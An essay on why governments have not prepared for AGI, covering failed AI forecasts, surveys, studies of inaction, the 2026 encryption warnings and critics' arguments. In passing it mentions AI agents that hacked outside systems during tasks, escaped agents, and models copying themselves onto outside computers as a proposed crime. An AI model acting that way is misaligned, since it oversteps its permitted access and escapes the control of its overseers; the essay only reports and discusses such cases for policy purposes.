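In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines still could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. The two men had watched programs prove theorems and play games, and expected the rest of human ability to follow soon.

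Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower mistake in 2016. He told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts. That year Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to order, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

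Self-driving cars have been late as well. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Driverless taxis eventually reached the public, one city at a time. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly works well in a demonstration but makes too many mistakes to be used as a taxi, and the remaining 1% took years of work.

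Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently overestimated the pace of progress as well. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing a reasonable case for very rapid progress in 2025, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt then made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to speed up research in 2026 by far less than METR later estimated.

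A single forecast can even be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam thinks this overstates what AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100. But thezvi thinks the research speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that AI Futures Project's researchers moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Many people shortened their timelines again after METR's November assessment, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

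These errors follow a rough pattern. AI has tended to pass tests with checkable answers sooner than forecasters expected, but has been slower than they expected to replace people in jobs. Simon's prediction does not fit neatly, because the machines of 1985 lacked the necessary abilities and had not replaced people in jobs either. The famous failures are also a biased sample, because a bold prediction that failed is more memorable than a cautious one.

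### Were sceptical officials wrong?

When the White House committee of 2016 and JASON in 2017 set AGI aside, neither had a measure of general ability comparable to METR's time horizon, which was published only in 2025. They therefore did not misread an exponential curve. Half a century of failed predictions like Simon's gave officials who knew that history good reason to distrust anyone who named a year for AGI.

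But the history shows that confident forecasts are unreliable, and "at least decades away" is also a confident forecast. An official who had learned from that history would have given a wide range of dates, including some early ones. The committee could have based such a range on the survey of AI researchers it cited. JASON was more dismissive, although it had no better way than Simon of predicting when AGI would arrive.

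Their scepticism was therefore reasonable in 2016 and 2017, though they expressed too much certainty. It became harder to defend after June 2022, when the MATH result showed that informed forecasters could underestimate the pace of progress by years. A sceptic could still say that doing well on tests doesn't show that AI can do a job, and the delays to radiology and driverless cars support this. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace half the civil service by a given date, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will soon be able to do research for the company building it, which wants to use it.

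Sceptics can be right that a forecast failed and still misjudge how fast AI is advancing. In August 2025, David Sacks claimed that predictions of a rapid take-off had proved wrong. Greenblatt, who had taken those predictions seriously, agreed the same month that progress had not been very fast. But he also calculated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Anyone who checked only whether the most dramatic forecasts had come true would have missed this acceleration.

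### Same present, different futures

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compares its staff with the American public. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed a nationally representative sample of 10,980 US adults in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll the same month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

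Anthropic employees and US adults largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed widely about its future. About a quarter of each group thought an existing system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that nine in ten employees expected AI to conduct such a study by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. By 2030, 91% of employees and 39% of the public expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults thought AI would never manage it, while at most 2% of employees did.

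Anthropic employees also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. Anthropic's researchers calculated the economic growth in 2030 implied by each group's answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives medians of 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Actual growth was 2.2% in 2025, so even the public's answers imply that it will more than double.

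Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, since two people can agree about today's AI and disagree only about whether its growth will be exponential. Other explanations fit too. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and its employees benefit financially when investors share that belief. Many of them have used unreleased models, but if that explained the whole pattern, they should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. Their jobs also differ from most people's, and AI can do more of a programmer's work than a plumber's.

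Familiarity with AI explains part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. The public's view may also be shifting, since the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44% in a separate September survey of 7,613 adults. The prediction about scientific studies has the earliest deadline, the end of 2027.

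## Why do officials who accept the possibility still not plan for it?

Doubt about when AGI will arrive cannot explain every delay. Ben Buchanan expected it soon and had no detailed plan for it, and British ministers would not name a date for a law even after citing experts who thought AGI possible by 2030. Psychologists and historians have studied people who accept a danger without preparing for it, mostly in cases of flood, fire and surprise attack. Their findings explain some of the delay, but the way governments are organised and the lack of an agreed proposal seem to explain more.

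### Pearl Harbor and 11 September

In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book about why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He thought officials assume a danger is unlikely because it looks strange, and therefore don't study it, so it stays unfamiliar. Yet he argued that attacking Hawaii was hardly reckless once Japan had decided to fight the United States at all.

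Schelling was writing about officials, so applying his point to government doesn't require extrapolating from students in a laboratory. But he drew it from a disaster that did happen, and most strange possibilities never do. His point also fit AGI better in 2016 than it does today, because the circle he described depends on nobody studying the danger, and Britain's AI Security Institute now studies it full time.

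The years before the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a closer match, because senior officials already accepted that al-Qaeda was dangerous. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, that they had understood Osama bin Laden was a danger. The commission believed them, but concluded that "the threat had not yet become compelling". Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had by then killed fewer than 50 Americans. The attacks killed thousands, but a week earlier even Richard Clarke, the White House official who pressed hardest for action, had asked his superiors to imagine only hundreds of deaths.

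Some officials had imagined something close to the September 11 attacks. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The commission called this a failure of imagination, but it was at least as much a failure to act on what people had imagined.

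These warnings stand out partly because we know what followed. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one among tens of thousands. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to justify precautions, but 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened thought the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made almost no difference. The reports and speeches of the past decade will look like clear warnings if AGI goes badly, but few people will remember them if it doesn't.

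### Floods and birds

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky cites research from 1962 which found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible. Dams can add to the problem by stopping small floods. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced one.

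The laboratory evidence for availability is mixed. In one experiment, most people wrongly thought that R was more often the first letter of an English word than the third, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. When psychologists repeated the exercise in the 1990s with a wider range of letters, they did not find the pattern this explanation predicts. Evidence from real floods is stronger. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a local flood, and sales then steadily fell back to their old level.

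Officials have statisticians and risk registers to keep them from relying on recent experience, but they still seem to prepare for the danger they saw last. The June 2026 order on frontier models tests only for hacking, the ability that alarmed Washington in Claude Mythos two months earlier. Minor incidents could also mislead officials about how bad a serious one would be, as minor floods do. If every escaped AI agent so far has done damage that engineers could repair in a week, a minister may come to assume that none will do worse.

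A related finding, called scope neglect, is that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the size of a problem. In a 1993 study, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the researchers had also described 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population. Many later surveys found that people would pay more to solve a bigger problem, though usually not in proportion.

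Yudkowsky thinks people react even more strangely to the prospect of everyone dying. He has observed that people who would never hurt a child hear about extinction and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar idea experimentally in 2019. They asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% to everybody was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80%. More thought so when prompted to consider the long-term future.

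Governments usually correct for scope neglect by multiplying the harm by its probability. Suppose Marovia has 10 million people and values preventing one death at €2 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone would mean 10,000 expected deaths, so preventing it would be worth up to €20 billion. At one in 100,000, it would be worth €200 million. An economist at the finance ministry could do this calculation in a minute, but nobody there would endorse either probability, and without one the disaster carries no weight in the budget.

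### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students at Columbia University fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it within six minutes. Of those seated with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten did.

Latané and Darley also tested groups of three ordinary students. If each had been as ready to act as the students who were alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

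1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. Many of those who stayed had decided it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, gives Latané and Darley's two explanations for why people in a group fail to act. They assume that somebody else will act, and the others' passivity makes them unsure whether to act themselves. In the smoke experiment, the others' passivity probably mattered more, since each student could see that nobody else was dealing with the problem.

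Later research has narrowed the finding. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a large review of earlier experiments found that it does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. In security camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, somebody stepped in during about nine in ten public fights and assaults. But that figure counts incidents in which at least one person helped, which is more likely in a crowd even if each person is less likely to help than they would be alone.

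*Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* lists several conditions that the review also found to weaken the effect, including obvious danger, the presence of an attacker, and a risk of physical harm from intervening. None of these applies to an official worried about AGI, because experts dispute the danger, there is no attacker, and raising the alarm risks embarrassment rather than injury. The original finding may therefore apply better to officials in a ministry than to witnesses of a street fight. However, the students were strangers with six minutes to act, while officials have years, can talk to one another and are paid to take responsibility.

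Washington and the AI industry may each be relying on the other to deal with the risk, like bystanders in the smoke-filled room. According to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, policymakers often think the companies have their systems under control, while people at the companies expect regulation to fix the problem. Google's chief executive has called the underlying risk pretty high, but expected humanity to rally as it grew. The account of what policymakers and companies think comes from campaigners describing their own meetings. They published it in 2025, before Amodei and other executives asked for binding limits.

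### Short terms and missing owners

A government pays for preparation immediately, but the benefit may come when its opponents are in office, and preventing a disaster doesn't win elections. In a 2009 study of American election results and disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

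This explains Buchanan's position better than it explains the position of today's leaders. He thought AGI would arrive after his administration had left office. Trump is in office until January 2029, and Burnham need not call an election until that summer. If the shorter forecasts are right, both could still be in power when AGI arrives, so even a selfish politician would have a reason to prepare.

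It is also often unclear whose job it would be to prepare. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise that simulated terrorists loading a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flying it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but would need the president to tell them when they could fire. According to the 9/11 Commission, there was no mechanism for asking him, and the exercise ended without a clear answer. In its chapter *How to do it?*, the commission wrote that before the attacks "no one was firmly in charge". Agencies had sometimes cooperated, but usually one agency defined the problem and asked the others for help.

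AGI would affect defence, employment, taxation and policing at once, so each department can easily regard it as mainly another's concern. Putting one office in charge helps only if it has the time and staff. In July 2001, for example, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch to assess al-Qaeda's strategy. The center struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

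### Too early or too late

An official with a clear responsibility for AGI would still have to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, acting too early can lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for fuller evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

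In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes and be able to shut those models down. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical study of what AI systems could do. He asked experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The new law had better evidence behind it, but the length of tasks AI could complete doubled roughly three times while he waited.

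Xavier recommends that governments decide in advance which findings would trigger stricter controls. They could then agree on a response without first agreeing on whether the danger is real. The White House committee of 2016 listed milestones on the way to AGI but didn't attach an action to any of them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that better evidence would not solve. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

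Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923. After lead poisoning killed several workers who made the additive, the government appointed a committee of experts, which in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. Carmakers then designed engines for leaded fuel and oil companies built refineries to produce it. The United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. Hospitals and power companies could come to depend on AI in the same way, and much faster.

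Collingridge's dilemma, which some people take to mean that early control is hopeless, is at least as good an argument for keeping technology easy to change. For instance, an official doesn't need to know what will go wrong to make hospitals prepare for losing their AI supplier.

### China and the stock market

Rivalry with China only partly explains why officials have no plan. When Trump cancelled the signing of an order on advanced models in May 2026, his reason was that if the United States slowed its AI companies and China did not, Americans would lose money and perhaps their lead. But deciding which agency would handle a runaway model does not slow any company down. Fear of China can even be a reason for restraint. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause some work on code-breaking, and that one worry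 among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

Governments that rely on a booming industry for growth and tax revenue also have a reason not to alarm its investors. Britain relied on its banks in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Adair Turner, who took over the financial regulator that autumn, told MPs in 2009 that politicians had pressed the regulator to supervise banks more lightly.

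There is no comparable testimony yet that a government dropped an AI plan to protect share prices, but officials have recently seen how a warning can move markets. In the first week of December 2026, US agencies and AI companies issued a series of warnings about encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday an American official was telling the public that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food. Officials who remember that week may hesitate before publishing a frank assessment of AGI.

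### Does anyone know what to ask for?

A minister who is convinced by a warning about AGI but receives no proposal has nothing to put before the cabinet. Klein complained to Buchanan that talk of AGI becomes vague as soon as somebody asks what to do about it. Timothy Lee agreed in a response on his site, Understanding AI, titled "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". He noted that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but it was unclear what that meant.

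People worried about AGI used to explain the inaction differently. In an online discussion in 2021, one of them said that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would alarm governments, while companies announcing plans for AGI were treated like any other exciting AI company. The participants mostly thought officials did not believe the companies. One pointed out that other firms were promising to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and make fusion power cheap, and that AGI might look to a government like one more such promise. The lack of a proposal for what to do was not among the main explanations. By 2025, the complaint was that officials believed in AGI but did not know what to do about it.

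By December 2026 officials had plenty of proposals, from Sanders and Casar's ban to Amodei's waiting period. Some conflict, since a government cannot both ban superintelligence and set conditions for building it. But nearly all of them would require outsiders to find out what the companies' most advanced models can do, so disagreement about a ban is a poor reason to put off inspections.

The explanation is also partly circular, because governments employ people to develop options for dealing with concerns. If nobody in government has that job for AGI, it is not surprising that no agreed option exists.

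### The public is already worried

Politicians sometimes neglect a risk because voters do not care about it, as happened with terrorism before 2001. The 9/11 Commission found no major national survey in the United States that asked about terrorism from January 2000 through August 2001.

American voters do care about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was too slow. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited in Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

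Public indifference is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of an American plan. Voters' priorities may still be part of the explanation, because people can worry about AI and still vote on the price of food. "Somewhat concerned" is also an easy answer to give a pollster. But a president who wanted to prepare for AGI would not have to persuade the public that there was something to prepare for.

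### A fast response to a specific threat

The encryption warnings of December 2026 are a useful test because US agencies did act on a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Much of the encryption that protects bank accounts, medical records and military messages relies on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve some of them. The NSA (2022) therefore told the owners and suppliers of national security networks which quantum-resistant methods they would need to adopt. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest.

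AI then made the problem more urgent. VandeHei reports that, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether every company agreed to the pause the administration requested.

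On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the agency that protects infrastructure (CISA) said in a joint release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged those responsible for national security systems to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include making an inventory of old encryption, requiring the new standards in purchases and planning to replace hardware that cannot be updated.

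Eight large technology companies endorsed the call the same day. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they would finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They added that the weaknesses they had found did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the attack that Anthropic had published.

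How fast the government moved depends on when you start counting. It warned the public two days after Anthropic's publication, but months after the first private talks and four years after the NSA had told network owners what to do. The warnings were also confusing, and Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Still, officials mostly had to bring forward an existing plan, which is much quicker than writing one.

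The same government has no comparable plan for AGI. Election calendars and rivalry with Beijing cannot be enough on their own to prevent action, because the government acted on encryption under the same pressures. Unfamiliarity cannot be enough either, since few officials can follow the mathematics of encryption. For encryption, the government had an agency with the expertise to handle the problem and an agreed remedy. Action was also easier politically, because companies could upgrade their encryption while continuing to build and sell better models. One case cannot show how much each of these advantages mattered.

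VandeHei also reports, without naming sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the government is already making decisions about frontier AI that the voluntary scheme of June 2026 does not mention, and outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions are good.

### Fourteen days

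Britain once set a limit on a technology decades before anyone could reach it. In 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, ministers asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Two years later the committee proposed making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Around the fifteenth day a faint line called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins.

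Scientists at the time could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. Two teams, in Britain and the United States, first reported growing them for 12 or 13 days in 2016, and they stopped because of the limit.

The committee did not have to predict when science would reach that point, so uncertainty about timing did not delay it. It also went ahead even though some members opposed all research on embryos and said so in a formal dissent. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped nearly all such research, but it ran out of time. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1990 and created an authority to license laboratories.

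Warnock had several advantages that an AI committee would lack. Her 14-day limit on embryo research was easy to check, whereas Kaplan found serious faults in OpenAI's proposed measure of AI ability within four days. No country expected the research to give it military superiority. The limit also prohibited nothing that scientists could do at the time, and it helped protect their work from an outright ban.

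Marovia could make it a crime to keep running an AI model that has copied itself onto outside computers without permission. Investigators could check whether a model had done this without measuring its intelligence, and few companies would admit to wanting a model that did. Such a law is easiest to pass before a company has a valuable product that breaks it.

The Warnock committee is also a precedent for acting when nobody knows what to ask for. In 1982 nobody had an agreed request on embryos either, and ministers appointed people to write one. But the process was slow, and Britain took eight years to get from appointing the committee to passing the law. At that pace, a commission on superintelligence that began work in January 2027 would lead to a law in 2035.

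## Could governments be right not to plan for it?

Some well-informed critics think a commission on superintelligence would be a mistake. Their arguments differ, and a government could accept any one of them and reject the others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for governments to handle through ordinary policymaking. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, regard AGI as a confused or self-serving idea. Other critics fear that talk of AGI starts races to build it. The policy writer Dean Ball expects AI to be transformative but opposes most proposals to regulate it.

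### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

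Their main premise is that a new AI ability affects society only at the end of a long chain of events. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build it into a product, early users try it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Suppose a model could route aircraft better than any air traffic controller. Somebody would still have to build a certified product, retrain the controllers and settle who is liable for a collision, and a smarter model would not remove those delays.

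Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. However well a model understands finance, it cannot move a bank's money unless the bank gives it access or it breaks in. They therefore doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because a system could keep improving its own design without gaining control of anything outside itself. They think AI will far surpass people at few real-world tasks, and not at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

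Their policy advice starts from a conflict between two kinds of preparation. People who fear superintelligence will want a few trusted authorities to control AI, while people who fear hackers, terrorists and monopolies will want to spread power more widely, often by giving defenders access to good models. A government that prepares for the wrong danger could therefore make the other one worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed this point in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading was partly feasible because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license new models, restrict what researchers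 publish, and tighten the rules as the technology improved. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would also stop a terrorist who had never used AI.

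Evidence on how people used AI in 2025 supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In a September guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, although it had offered these models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. By May 2026, US economic growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5%. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about the labour market but not about the risks, writing that cars changed the world too but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

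The argument is weakest when there are few steps between developing AI and using it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while people were testing AI agents, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. A company that uses its own models for AI research also skips most of the steps, since it doesn't have to persuade buyers or wait for a regulator.

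They once dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think people feel this way because new abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They also say they should have explained that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

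Their best-known opponents are the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, whose response, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their claims. One is that governments should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

### Is AGI a confused or self-serving idea?

Mueller argues in *The Myth of AGI* that predictions of doom combine three fallacies. People assume that a machine can have a single "general" intelligence, that it would have desires and a will to survive as humans do, and that superior calculation would give it almost unlimited power over the physical world. He thinks that if those assumptions are false, governments should regulate particular uses of AI and not try to regulate AGI.

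He is right that intelligence does not bring unlimited power. But a machine doesn't need humanlike desires to be dangerous. The agents that hacked outside systems in 2026 were carrying out tasks people had given them.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer reportedly estimated that the company was "80 per cent of the way" to AGI, according to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. Officials can't do much with that figure when nobody agrees on what counts as AGI.

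The British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI sensibly argued that risk comes from what a system can do and how people use it, whether or not the system counts as AGI. Officials worried about models that copy themselves can test for copying without defining general intelligence. This answers Mueller's objection to planning, but not his objection to laws that use the term "AGI".

*The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, is more concerned with who benefits from the idea. It describes the promise of transformative AGI as central to companies' sales pitch to investors. It cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI scientist, which was reportedly worth $30 billion in March 2025 despite having no product. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence also turns immediate questions about lost jobs, biased algorithms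 and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control.

Present harms can be severe, and an inquiry into superintelligence would not have helped the victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The country's tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a program that scored applicants' risk, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

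But there is little evidence that attention to AGI crowds out attention to harms like these. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public concern, and the results may not apply to officials, whose time is scarcer. The EU delayed its rules for AI in hiring and exams but not its powers over frontier models. This looks like what AI Now fears, although the main reason for the delay was that technical standards were unfinished.

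Commercial motives are a good reason to distrust a company's estimate of how close AGI is, but they don't explain why academics with nothing to sell, or Britain's AI Security Institute, are worried too.

### Does talk of AGI start a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage will cut corners on safety, and the rival will see this and do the same. The government might also try to sabotage its rival's data centres.

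Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed about 1,000, and the Soviet Union built enough to overtake it.

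Warnings about AGI have also encouraged people to build it. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about superintelligence, might have done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

This is a strong argument against announcing a Manhattan Project for AGI, but a much weaker one against preparing for AGI in other ways. If Marovia decides which minister would handle an escaped model, other countries have no reason to feel threatened. A secret programme to test frontier models for military use is a harder case, because outsiders could mistake it for an attempt to build a weapon. Companies are already racing for customers and investors, so silence from governments would not stop them.

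### Transformative, but best left mostly unregulated

Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and had earlier opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Yet in his early 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he asked readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, to treat substantial automation of AI research as a near-term possibility. Much of that research consists of improving how software runs, conducting experiments and building interfaces. Ball regards a great deal of this as software engineering, which AI models are already highly competent at.

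Someone can accept all this and still oppose most regulation. Legislators would have to write rules for systems that don't exist yet, and bad rules are hard to repeal. Letting a government decide who may use AI also becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the military's use of its models. Kapoor and Narayanan, who disagree with Ball about how fast AI will change things, cite this as a worrying example of government control.

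Ball still thinks the automation of AI research changes the field enough to justify "targeted policy action", whatever the outcome. His position is therefore mainly an argument against binding decisions, the last of the five levels of engagement. It offers little support for a government that has not assessed AGI or written an emergency plan, because neither step would restrict any company.

### Have events favoured the sceptics?

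In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers were acting as if it were imminent. But the survey question was narrower than that title suggests. A researcher could doubt that bigger models would be enough and still expect AGI within five years by another method.

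The mathematical results of 2026 make the researchers' doubts look less well founded. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing on each. It is hard to say whether the 76% were wrong, because since the survey companies have both enlarged their models and changed how they train them, and no system has met the stricter definitions of AGI.

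*But Dumbo could already fly?*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, responds sceptically to the first big result, an unreleased OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős conjecture in May. A mathematician later got a publicly available version of ChatGPT to reproduce the disproof. The result might therefore show that OpenAI had searched many problems until it found one that AI could solve, and not that its new model was smarter. This is a fair criticism of how the company presented the result, but it is less reassuring about AI, because it means that a model already on sale could do original mathematics and people had not noticed.

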